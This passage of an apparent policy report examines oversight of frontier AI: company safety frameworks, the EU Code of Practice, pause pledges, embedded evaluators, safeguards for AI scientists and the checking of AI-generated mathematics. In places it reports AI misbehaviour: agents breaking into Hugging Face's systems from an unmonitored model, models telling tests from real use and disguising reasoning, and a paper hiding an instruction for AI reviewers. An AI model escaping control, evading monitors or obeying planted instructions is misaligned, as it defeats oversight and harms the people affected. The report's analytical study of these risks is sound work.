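| Who oversees? | A Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive and the board | Management, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group; a board committee may oversee | Internal governance bodies |
| What do they oversee? | The risks from the company's models, and plans for safeguards | Each model and its safeguards | Each model's critical capabilities and its safety case |
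| When? | In periodic Risk Reports | In research, before internal use and before release | Before release, and for some capabilities before large-scale internal use |
| What power to stop? | Leaders can delay a model, but no longer promise to do so whatever rivals do | Management can pause training or hold back a model | Governance bodies can withhold approval |
| How is competence secured? | Specialist staff, and expertise requirements for outside evaluators | Specialist staff and advisers | Specialist staff |
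| Who checks from outside? | METR with near-employee access, and other evaluators | Four research groups with narrower access | METR, in its exercise of early 2026 |

Stopping a model requires equipment as well as authority. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, OpenAI has built a "Control Room" that can stop further model output in research work within 35 seconds of an order. It is built into the computing infrastructure, so research teams don't each have to build their own stop button. The design is promising, but the 35 seconds don't include the time it takes someone to notice the problem and give the order.

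Competence is the least developed part of all three. A company can have excellent specialists and reassign them the following month. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had broken up that team, which OpenAI denies. Readers of OpenAI's framework could not have told which account is right, because a list of thresholds does not show how many qualified people are there to apply them.

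### The EU's Code of Practice

In Europe this kind of policy also has a legal role. Developers can show that they comply with Article 55 of the AI Act by following a code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. The code's safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. A company that signs the chapter must write a safety framework and give it to the AI Office, then submit a report on each model when the model goes on the market. The company must always consider four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over AI.

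The chapter explains how to organise oversight in more detail than the companies' own policies do. Signatories must assign responsibility for supervising risk at board level, for managing it, for supporting and monitoring that work, and for independently checking that it happens. The people responsible must have enough staff, money, information and computing power. This is a more useful description of what a safety committee needs than a general demand for competence, although a company can still dispute how much is enough.

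It also contains a stopping rule. Signatories may proceed with development or release only if they judge the systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise, they must take steps such as restricting or withdrawing the model. But each company defines in advance what level of risk it will accept, as under NIST's framework, so a strict developer and a relaxed one could reach opposite decisions about the same model.

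Signatories must normally also bring in independent external evaluators. They are exempt if they can show that the model is as safe as one that has already passed an assessment, or if they search for qualified evaluators and find none. The second exception is understandable, since few organisations can do this work, but it means a shortage of evaluators weakens the rule.

### Unsettled science and neglected practice

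Bengio and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts 12 companies that published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025, and notes that most such efforts remain voluntary. It too warns that agents leave people less opportunity to intervene. Its main concern about evidence is that pre-release tests do not reliably predict how a model will behave after release. Models have also become better at distinguishing tests from real use. Each step of a frontier framework depends on the evaluation, so even a careful committee with full authority can approve a dangerous model if the test results are misleading.

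*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reviews the literature on each stage of risk management, from planning to mitigation, and sorts the problems it identifies into three types. In the first, experts lack scientific or technical agreement. In the second, AI companies' practices conflict with established risk management. In the third, there is agreement on what to do, but organisations do not do it, or do it badly.

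Their discussion of misuse gives examples that seem to fit the first and last of these. Methods for predicting how people might misuse a frontier model remain immature, partly because its abilities change with the instructions and tools it gets. One developer could not fix that by being more diligent. But Ziosi and colleagues also find that most organisations do not systematically list possible misuses. Companies could make such lists with existing methods. The researchers also find that companies are inconsistent in publishing the documents that describe a model's intended uses and limits.

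The July break-in at the AI company Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents attacked its systems, is another example. The Next Web reports that OpenAI admitted it had not been monitoring the model that escaped. Experts disagree about how well monitoring works on a model that can disguise its reasoning, but hardly anyone would defend leaving such a model unmonitored. OpenAI has since made a more detailed form of monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs, which requires about 20% more computing. The extra computing may help explain why a company would neglect a safeguard it accepts is valuable.

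Letting rivals influence what counts as safe enough may conflict with established practice. Ziosi and colleagues describe risk management as setting criteria for acceptable risk first and then reducing risk until it meets them. C# Corner's *OpenAI Updates Framework to Tackle AI Risks* describes a clause that lets OpenAI adjust its approach if another company releases a risky model without strong safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, and safety must remain strong. The clause has some logic, because withholding a capability does less good once anyone can get it elsewhere. An aircraft manufacturer, however, could not justify lowering its safety standards by pointing to a competitor's unsafe planes.

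Ziosi and colleagues caution that an area may have few listed problems because researchers understand it too poorly to identify them. They also leave out monitoring and review, reporting, and consultation to keep the paper manageable. Much of what overseers do falls under those headings, so the paper is a better guide to how companies assess risk than to whether anyone supervises the assessment.

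### Whether a developer must stop

In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic dropped an earlier pledge to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. Semafor and Transformer reported in February 2026 that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that stopping would not help anyone while competitors went ahead. The new policy similarly argues that if careful developers stop and others do not, the least careful will set the pace, and those who stopped will no longer be able to do safety research on the most advanced models.

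This argument depends on how much a lone pause would increase the risk from rivals. Suppose a careful developer's work carries a 1% chance of catastrophe and a rival's carries 3%, for a combined risk of just under 4%. If the careful developer stops and nothing else changes, the total falls to 3%. The pause makes the world more dangerous only if it raises the rival's risk by more than about one percentage point. That could happen, for instance, if customers and researchers moved to the rival, or if the rival no longer felt pressure to match its competitor's safeguards. Anthropic may be right that it would, but nobody has measured the effect.

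Critics worry most about what replaces the pledge. Chris Painter of METR, who saw a draft, told *Time* that without fixed thresholds danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm. The new condition is also easy to evade, because in a close race every developer can claim that it has no significant lead, and if they all follow the same rule, none of them stops. The old pledge would have been most valuable in this situation, when developers had a lot to lose by stopping. Anthropic could reply that a promise it would probably break under such pressure protects nobody, and that governments can at least learn what they are facing from an honest Risk Report.

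Both sides tend to understate how much the length of a pause matters. The competitive argument is fairly convincing against an indefinite halt by one company, but much weaker against a delay of several weeks to finish a particular safeguard. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for about that long, and still released the model. OpenAI says it has also held back a later version, GPT-6.1 Astra, for more safety work. Companies can evidently pause without an unconditional pledge to do so. But these decisions came after a serious security incident, so we can't infer from them what a company would do if its only warning were a worrying test result.

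### Outsiders inside the laboratories

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly received a nearly finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is not enough. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release. Many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use. A model that recognises a test may also behave differently in it. Apollo, which tests models for deception, has a stake in this kind of work, but the argument is sound because nobody can check a company's internal monitoring by sending questions to a finished chatbot.

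On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside it with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match this. Nine days later, GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommended that these assessments run continuously and that evaluators publish detailed reports at least every quarter. It also recommended that the assessments cover how a company monitors its own agents, what those agents have permission to do, and how well its models follow their developers' intentions.

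Anthropic has gone further in carrying out the pledge. On 15 October it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. The team has six members, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, and Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. Customer data, confidential exchanges with lawyers and the models' architecture are generally off limits. METR can publish its conclusions without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed beforehand, and METR can say publicly if it thinks the redactions go too far.

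Anthropic's choice of Accenture as its first embedded evaluator is less reassuring. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture may do honest work, but it has more to lose from reporting an unwelcome finding than a nonprofit that takes no money from the developer.

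OpenAI announced its first phase on 16 November, with four research groups. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will assess alignment and monitoring on the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training by trial and reward. Transluce will review OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, so its role is closer to a consultant's than an auditor's.

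The terms are much narrower than Altman's pledge. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that the access is not comparable to an employee's. The pilot lasts six weeks from early December, and OpenAI approves the embedded staff and decides any requests for more access. Apollo gets four months, but Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can speak with and may withhold information for technical, security or commercial reasons. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. She argues that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. Mowshowitz (2026),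 in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilot and its choice of partners but concludes that it doesn't meet the September commitment.

OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can also ask to speak to more employees. Some limits are reasonable, because evaluators may work for several rival companies and publishing a security flaw before the developer has fixed it could help attackers.

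Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, a restriction that is harder to defend on those grounds. It may study at least one such model, and internal use is one of the main reasons for bringing evaluators inside, but the public will learn nothing directly from that work. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board does receive the complete findings. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, keeps editorial control over its report and will disclose which requests the company refused, so readers will be able to see some of the limits.

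Access also depends on whether employees feel free to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for violating its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, says former colleagues are now afraid to speak.

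Evaluators also need time. After the Hugging Face incident, outside investigators had six days on site at OpenAI, and Mother Jones reports that the volume of material forced them to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents with worse judgement than their own. A longer stay would ease that problem, but they would still have no authority over the programme. METR can publish a warning and Transluce can take a concern to the board's committee, but the company decides whether to continue training.

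## AI scientists: proposed safeguards and trials of AI-run research

AI agents now do part of the research that goes into new AI models, and similar agents plan and run experiments in chemistry and biology. They create two problems for oversight: an agent may do something dangerous during a project, and it may produce results faster than people can check them. Most proposed safeguards address the danger, but most of the evidence so far is about checking results.

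### Licences, aligned agents and restricted tools

Tang, Jin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Risks of AI scientists* that developers of AI scientists should put risk control ahead of greater autonomy. They classify the risks by the user's intent, the scientific field and what is harmed. A user may ask for something harmful outright, split a harmful project into parts that each look innocent, or mean well and still get a dangerous result. The risks by field are chemical, biological, radiological, physical and informational, plus those of emerging technologies. The harm may be to the natural environment, human health, or society and the economy. For example, if a robot combines the wrong substances in a well-meant experiment and releases a toxic gas, that is an unintended chemical risk to human health.

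Intent matters most for choosing a safeguard. An agent that refuses harmful requests stops malicious users but can still cause accidents. Tang and colleagues point out that existing safety benchmarks for scientific agents mainly test refusals, so a good score covers only a small part of the problem.

The first proposed safeguard is human regulation. Users would need a licence, as drivers do, and would get it by taking a course and passing a test on responsible use. Developers would need certification, as car manufacturers do. Committees with expertise in AI safety, modelled on the boards that approve clinical studies, would assess projects instead of relying on what researchers choose to disclose. Auditors would monitor usage logs, but to protect confidential research, outside monitors would mostly see anonymised and aggregated patterns, and only critical incidents would get a detailed external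 review. This makes the audit weakest against a user who splits a harmful project into parts, since each part would look ordinary in aggregate figures.

The second safeguard is alignment, which means training the agent to act as people intend and to follow safe practice. Filtering individual outputs isn't enough, because steps that are harmless on their own can be dangerous in combination. The agent would have to learn how experienced researchers work, but data on this is scarce because scientists seldom publish a record of every step they took. Tang and colleagues also propose starting each agent on well-understood, low-risk tasks and giving it more freedom as it meets safety criteria.

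The third safeguard restricts the agent's tools and uses feedback from its surroundings. A developer can limit an agent to a fixed list of actions, such as reading files but not writing them. The agent can also rehearse an experiment in a simulated laboratory before running it. For the most sensitive tools, Tang and colleagues suggest that a committee of human experts could approve each request. They accept that thorough checks slow the work down. At ten minutes each, 50 requests a day would take the committee more than eight hours. They therefore also propose a faster layer, in which the agent can make urgent safety decisions using templates that people have validated in advance.

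The paper argues for these measures but contains no experiment comparing laboratories with and without them. Tang and colleagues state that they neither developed nor tested attacks on existing AI scientists. They mention initial tests on chemical synthesis agents in support of their criteria for adversarial testing, but give no data. They may be right that regulation, access controls and privacy technology are the most effective defences, but they did not measure how well any of these work.

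Licensing is the hardest part to assess. Driving examiners can learn what drivers need to know from a long record of accidents. No comparable record exists for AI scientists, so it is unclear what the exam should contain. A licence might well prevent accidents caused by ignorance, but it would do less against a trained scientist with bad intentions, and little against an agent that makes a mistake its licensed user cannot recognise.

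### What later proposals adopt and reject

The 2024 preprint of the same paper, *Prioritizing Safeguarding Over Autonomy*, already included the licence for users, and used early chemistry agents such as ChemCrow and Coscientist as examples. Later proposals emphasise other measures.

The parts about tools and logs have gained the most support. The Singapore Consensus of 2026 includes much the same measures for agents in general, under its principles of least privilege and auditability. *SafeScientist* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also focuses on making the agent itself safer, and Zhu was one of Tang's co-authors.

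*Benefits and Risks of Using AI Agents in Research* takes a narrower approach to human regulation. A key step is for people to decide which research tasks they should not automate, for instance when a laboratory considers buying an agent or a journal writes its guidelines. This is easier to introduce than a licence because it requires no new licensing authority, but a careless laboratory could still automate tasks it should not.

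Wang (2026), in *AI agents are 'aeroplanes for the mind'*, shares Tang's doubts about autonomy and argues that complete automation should not be the central goal, and that designers should preserve creativity, responsibility and surprise. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues go further. According to United Nations University's *Beyond AGI*, they propose a "Scientist AI" that would try to understand the world without acting in it. People would then have to carry out every experiment themselves, which would remove the danger of an agent acting unsupervised but also much of the saving in labour.

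None of these proposals makes a user licence its main safeguard. The EU's AI Act does not introduce one either, and it exempts systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. The closest existing practice may be companies vetting customers before giving them access to dangerous capabilities, as OpenAI does with defenders who want to use Astra's cyber skills. OpenAI decides who qualifies, whereas Tang and colleagues want outside standards.

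### Where a person can check a research project

A university laboratory might ask an AI scientist connected to a robotic bench to find an enzyme that breaks down a common plastic at room temperature.

A person can check the research question before the agent spends any money. The head of the laboratory knows the purpose of the work, and a review committee can ask about it. A biologist can then read the plan and remove any hazardous steps. But the agent will revise its plan as results come in, so approving the first version does little to ensure that later versions are safe. The laboratory could require fresh approval whenever the agent proposes adding a new organism, substance or machine.

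The best point for human review is probably the purchase of materials. The order is a short, concrete list that a purchasing officer outside the project can check, and a supplier may refuse a suspicious order. An hour's delay hardly matters when delivery takes days. The check fails only for materials the lab already has.

Nobody can approve every movement of a robot arm during an experiment, so the laboratory has to rely on a technician with a stop button and on fixed limits for temperature and volume. These safeguards have to work the first time because a spill cannot be undone.

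Mistakes in the analysis don't injure anyone in the laboratory, but they are easier to overlook. A statistician can rerun the agent's code and compare the paper with the full log, including experiments the agent ran but left out, which isn't possible with only the finished paper.

Peer review of the finished paper is the last check, and it is a weak one. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments in which NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. Journals also miss simpler faults. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports an audit of nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers, led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University. It found that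 about one in 277 papers from the first seven weeks of 2026 cited a work that does not exist, which a referee could have discovered by looking up the reference.

An accepted paper proves little about an AI scientist. In 2025, one of three AI Scientist-v2 manuscripts submitted to a conference workshop scored above the acceptance threshold. Kirgis and colleagues object that generating papers is cheap and developers need not report their rejections. If each poor paper had a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submitted 20 would have an 88% chance of at least one acceptance.

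### Two research questions and two rejections

Kirgis and colleagues therefore tried a different method, which they call a shadow evaluation. They gave an agent the central question of a strong but unpublished paper and asked the paper's authors to grade the result as they would a conference submission. The agent could not find the answer online, and the graders had worked on the same question for months.

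They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One is about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other is about detecting when a model for tabular data is given data unlike what it was built for. Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, including a one-day extension, $3,000 to spend on the model, additional compute credits, and open web access.

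The agents did the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashed computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset complete papers. People intervened three times, without steering the research. They fixed a bug in the software that ran the agents, extended the deadline, and asked for a rewrite because the drafts were incomprehensible.

The researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both results. On a scale from 1 to 6, the paper on personas got a 2 and the one on tabular data got a 1. The agents started with sensible ideas, similar to the researchers' own, but dropped them after small, weak tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. The tabular agent tried a few signals, which failed, and concluded that no useful signal existed. Its grader called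 this conclusion "a huge leap".

Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented data. The agents gave up more marketable claims when the evidence went against them. An overseer could therefore have trusted the agents' record of what they did, but not their judgement of its quality. Poor judgement is less worrying than deception, but an expert needs days to check for it in a single paper.

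The trial also gives some evidence on whether AI can do this checking. The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, including a copy of the model that saw only the finished paper. Over fifteen rounds, this internal reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the faults that the human experts later found. But it listed the fatal faults among many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient of the outside review tools. Since both papers were bad, Kirgis and colleagues could not tell whether the internal reviewer recognised quality or rejected everything.

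The trial covered only two questions, a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI system had written the papers, had their own approach to defend, and were co-authors of the trial. These biases matter less because the verdicts were not close. A repeat on one question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures, so they are not specific to one model or one set of software. But stronger models have appeared since, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of them.

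The results also apply only to open-ended research. Developers report that their own agents have already beaten human experts on tasks with a fixed score, such as training a small model as fast as possible. People add least to such work because a program can measure the result. They are much harder to replace in deciding whether a question is worth asking or whether an answer settles it.

### The burden of checking 722 manuscripts

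Mathematics should be the easiest field in which to verify an AI scientist's work. It involves no dangerous materials, and a computer can check a proof line by line if someone translates it into a formal language such as Lean. Even so, OpenAI's recent releases show that much work remains.

In February 2026 OpenAI published its attempts at ten research problems that mathematicians had set as a challenge. It warned in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. Experts then reviewed the attempts, and Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that at least five were probably correct and that one OpenAI had been confident about was wrong. For a later set of ten results, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* states that the company's staff take responsibility for the proofs' correctness and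 helped to formalise them in Lean.

According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI gave an unreleased model roughly 4,000 problems and, on 6 October, published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. The average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time. OpenAI consulted an independent group of mathematicians on how to release the work, but the group did not endorse the findings.

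Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results in OpenAI's AI-generated math manuscripts came with a Lean proof. OpenAI describes the manuscripts as raw research data and concedes that results without such a proof may contain errors. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* notes that some of the most prominent results also departed from the standard procedure. People edited one of these papers, which makes a claim about where the Riemann zeta function, central to the study of prime numbers, has no zeros, to make it readable.

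If each group has one main result, about 216 main results lacked a machine-checked proof on release. At three hours each, the model could have produced them one after another in 27 days. A mathematician who needed two weeks to check each would take more than eight years. The two weeks are an assumption, and some proofs will take an expert an afternoon, but others may take months.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after release because of a wrong sign, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI revised 14 others, in some cases repairing proofs. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the sign error, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that it found the problems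 in an internal audit. In both accounts, the error was found after publication.

Reviewers have since given mixed verdicts. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some of those without Lean proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop that he would probably have deleted if a stranger had emailed them to him. Hector Pasten, in Chile, found that citation of other people's work was better in the papers he looked at. The physicist and mathematician Michael Douglas of Harvard University spoke of a new era.

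Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, which would help reviewers a good deal. The 372 groups are about 9% of the problems posed, but outsiders can't tell how often the model gave up on the rest and how often it wrote a convincing but false proof that OpenAI caught. If false proofs were common, mathematicians should be much more suspicious of the unchecked manuscripts.

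When a proof is written in Lean, a computer can confirm that it establishes the formal statement, but a person still has to confirm that this statement is the one the paper claims to prove. In September OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code probably does contain a valid solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Even if the Lean proof is valid, it does not show that the written proof is correct.

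The meaning of a result needs human judgement as well. OpenAI also claims to have made part of the theory behind particle physics mathematically rigorous, in a 1,147-page proof. A critical blog post, *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, notes that the experts' assessments mainly checked whether the Lean code matched the claims made in prose. It disputes OpenAI's description of one part as a completion of the Standard Model, the accepted theory of elementary particles, because the construction has no Higgs field. Lean cannot detect this kind of overstatement because it is in the description, not the proof.

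The extra work of checking AI-assisted research will extend beyond one company's output. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 25% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged the use of AI in August 2026, up from 4% in April. Referees may be tempted to hand this work to a language model, but a paper can contain hidden instructions to the model. Retraction Watch describes a published paper, since retracted, with an instruction hidden in a figure that told any AI reviewer to give a good review.

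### When AI systems do AI research

OpenAI and Anthropic have published measures of how much of their own research AI does. At OpenAI, more than half of the successful agent tasks that ran for four to eight hours needed human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). Anthropic reported in September that, as of August, Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development. It also said that no subset of the work it measured was fully autonomous.

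Both figures are self-reported, and they measure different things. OpenAI's covers only successful tasks, so it leaves out those that failed despite help or for lack of it. Anthropic used its own models to rate who was leading, and outsiders can't easily trust those ratings unless people check them. "Leading" under supervision could also mean anything from close daily direction to a glance at the result. Still, the figures fit reasonably well with the trial by Kirgis and colleagues. In that trial, agents that got no guidance on the research produced papers that experts rejected, while many of OpenAI's successful tasks had a person's help. The comparison is only suggestive, because OpenAI's tasks were shorter and probably better defined.

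AI research is harder to oversee than the enzyme project, partly because it lacks the best points for checks. An agent that studies language models doesn't order chemicals or move a robot arm. It needs computing power, which its employer has already bought, so the nearest equivalent to a purchasing officer is whoever approves large training runs, and many smaller experiments will never reach that person. Tang and colleagues designed their safeguards mainly for physical laboratories, and a committee for hazardous substances would have nothing to review in AI research of this kind.

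Lean can check mathematical proofs, but no comparable program exists for most of the results. No program can certify that a new training method makes a model safe, for example. Researchers have to run tests and interpret them, and both steps require the judgement that the agents lacked in the trial. Checking will become harder if agents improve so much that people can't follow their work. *Autonomous artificial intelligence, scientific research, and human values* asks how people could control, verify or trust the outputs of science they don't understand.

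Mistakes can also carry over into later work. A wrong proof in a mathematics paper misleads its readers, including those who build on it in later papers. An error in AI research can end up in the next model or in the monitoring software used to oversee it. If an agent helps write a monitor that misses one kind of sabotage, every later agent under that monitor is a little less supervised than the staff believe, and the people reading the monitor's reports have no reason to check again.

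Finally, developers have a strong motive to remove the human overseer. A hospital that keeps a radiologist at the screen gives up some speed, but a laboratory racing to build the next model may see each intervention as lost time. A fall in the share of OpenAI's tasks that need intervention would look like progress in automation, but it would be good news for oversight only if the missing interventions had been unnecessary. To find out, a company would have to record why each intervention was made, and especially whether it corrected a mistake that the agent had not noticed.

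## Surveys and public statements: who shares the view and who does not

Large majorities of AI governance specialists and of the American public favour more oversight of AI. They agree much less about who should carry it out and whether it should include the power to stop development. The surveys mostly cover oversight of the companies that develop AI, and hardly any cover the people who check an AI system's output.

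### Measures that almost every expert supports

In spring 2023 the Centre for the Governance of AI sent 92 experts 50 statements about what "AGI labs" should do. AGI labs are companies that aim to build artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at a wide range of mental tasks. Fifty-one experts answered, 25 of them from such companies. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports that 98% agreed that labs should assess the risks of powerful models before release, test them for dangerous capabilities and commission third-party audits. On average, 85% of respondents agreed with a statement and less than 5% disagreed.

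The statement on audits reads "AGI labs should commission third-party model audits before deploying powerful models". It doesn't specify who pays the auditor or what happens if the auditor objects. An audit by Accenture, which Anthropic pays and already does business with, could satisfy this wording, and so could one by Transluce, which takes no money from OpenAI. Schuett and colleagues suspect that their abstract wording raised agreement, but think it helps find ideas that others can make specific.

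In a second survey, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024), 76 experts judged whether each of 27 measures would effectively reduce four kinds of risk, such as disruption of critical infrastructure. Depending on the risk, 62–87% agreed that third-party audits before release would be effective, 70–86% agreed that risk assessments before release would be, and 70–91% agreed that reporting incidents and sharing security information would be.

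But Uuk and colleagues told respondents to assume that the law required each measure, companies carried it out well and a competent regulator supervised it. This rules out most of the ways an audit can fail, such as an unskilled auditor or a company that ignores the findings. The percentages show how much experts expect from audits under good conditions. Finding out whether real audits reduce harm would require comparing outcomes with and without them.

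Neither survey included a question on whether a person should approve an AI system's outputs. Their results therefore support the committees and outside evaluators in the frontier frameworks much more directly than the overseers in Article 14 of the EU AI Act.

The choice of respondents probably inflates the agreement as well. Both teams invited people they considered leading experts, and people who work on AI governance tend to think it is needed. Uuk and two of his five co-authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter limits on AI. Uuk's team invited 303 people, but only a quarter took part. Industry experts made up 17% of those invited but 8% of those who answered.

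Non-response matters less for the 2023 survey than for the 2024 one. If 50 of the 51 respondents in 2023 supported audits and all 41 people who didn't reply opposed them, 54% of those invited would still be in favour. In the 2024 survey, the 87% who agreed were about 66 of the 76 respondents, or 22% of those invited. The 227 people who didn't reply surely don't all disagree, but the survey can't show how many do.

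AI researchers may also want safeguards without wanting a law. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) surveyed roughly 250 of them on AI systems that might have experiences. On a scale from −2 to 2, their average support was 0.79 for developers adopting safeguards now, but −0.09 for governments regulating now. The public's average for regulation was 0.81. The topic is unusual, so researchers might well answer differently about cyberattacks or biological weapons.

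### Measures on which experts divide

Even the least popular ideas in the 2023 survey met little outright opposition. The most disagreement, 16%, was with the statement that labs should avoid releasing models much more capable than any existing ones. Fifteen percent opposed letting researchers from rival labs scrutinise a model before release, and 14% disagreed that labs should open-source powerful models only if they can show that doing so is safe enough. That condition makes the last statement easier to accept than a ban on open-sourcing would be.

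Company staff were the most supportive group overall, but they were less supportive than others of some measures that would constrain their employers. Their average score for notifying a government before release was 0.5, compared with 1.5 among academics. For pausing development after finding "sufficiently dangerous capabilities", their average was 1.4, compared with 1.9 among other respondents. Neither difference was statistically significant in such a small sample. Because of the word "sufficiently", people can also agree on a pause while disagreeing about when it should start.

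Uuk and colleagues described a stricter rule, under which a third party sets red lines and a company must halt immediately if a model crosses one. Between 51% and 78% of respondents thought it would be effective, depending on the risk. Neither survey asked about state licences for developers or users, so neither shows whether experts would support the licences that Tang and colleagues propose for AI scientists.

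Recent surveys on specific measures are scarce. The MIT AI Risk Initiative surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025, but it asked them how severe and likely various risks are, which sectors are vulnerable and who should address the risks, according to *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026). For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading AI researchers. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but the group disagreed about how to govern it.

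The best recent data on national security practitioners' views come from the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security*, a survey also supported by the Future of Life Institute. The 111 respondents answered between 30 April and 15 July 2026, just before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. On cybersecurity, 93% wanted some regulatory standard for AI, but no single option had a majority. Mandatory federal requirements across all sectors got 26%, standards for each sector 31%, and a mixture of federal and sector rules 36%. The 93% therefore doesn't show that most respondents would favour a particular bill.

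The same people doubted that human control would work. None was highly confident that operators could regain control of a cyber AI that had gone rogue, and 48% said it would depend entirely on how the system was built and used. Yet 96% said humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*. These answers are consistent, because distrust of a machine can be a reason to want human control. But the 96% figure reflects opinion about who should decide, so it is not evidence that human decision-makers catch machine errors.

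### What the public wants, and how wording changes it

In an Associated Press-NORC poll of October 2026, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important that the government ensure AI stays under human control. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 citizens in February and March, and 65% said that government had done too little to regulate AI, while 8% said it had done too much (The Brighter Side of News, *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI*).

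None of these questions mentions a trade-off. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reports a Gallup survey with a question that did. 80% of respondents wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly, while 9% preferred speed even if it meant fewer rules. In the same survey, 97% agreed that AI safety and security should be subject to rules, according to *AI Polling Memo* (2026) by the advocacy group Public Citizen. The trade-off may explain much of the 17-point gap, though the two questions also differ in other ways.

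Slower development is a weak test of people's commitment to stricter rules, however, because someone who thinks AI is moving too fast would see it as a benefit. Pollsters would learn more by naming a loss that respondents care about. In the Annenberg survey, 57% expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research, so a question that made people choose between stricter rules and earlier treatments might well produce a much closer result.

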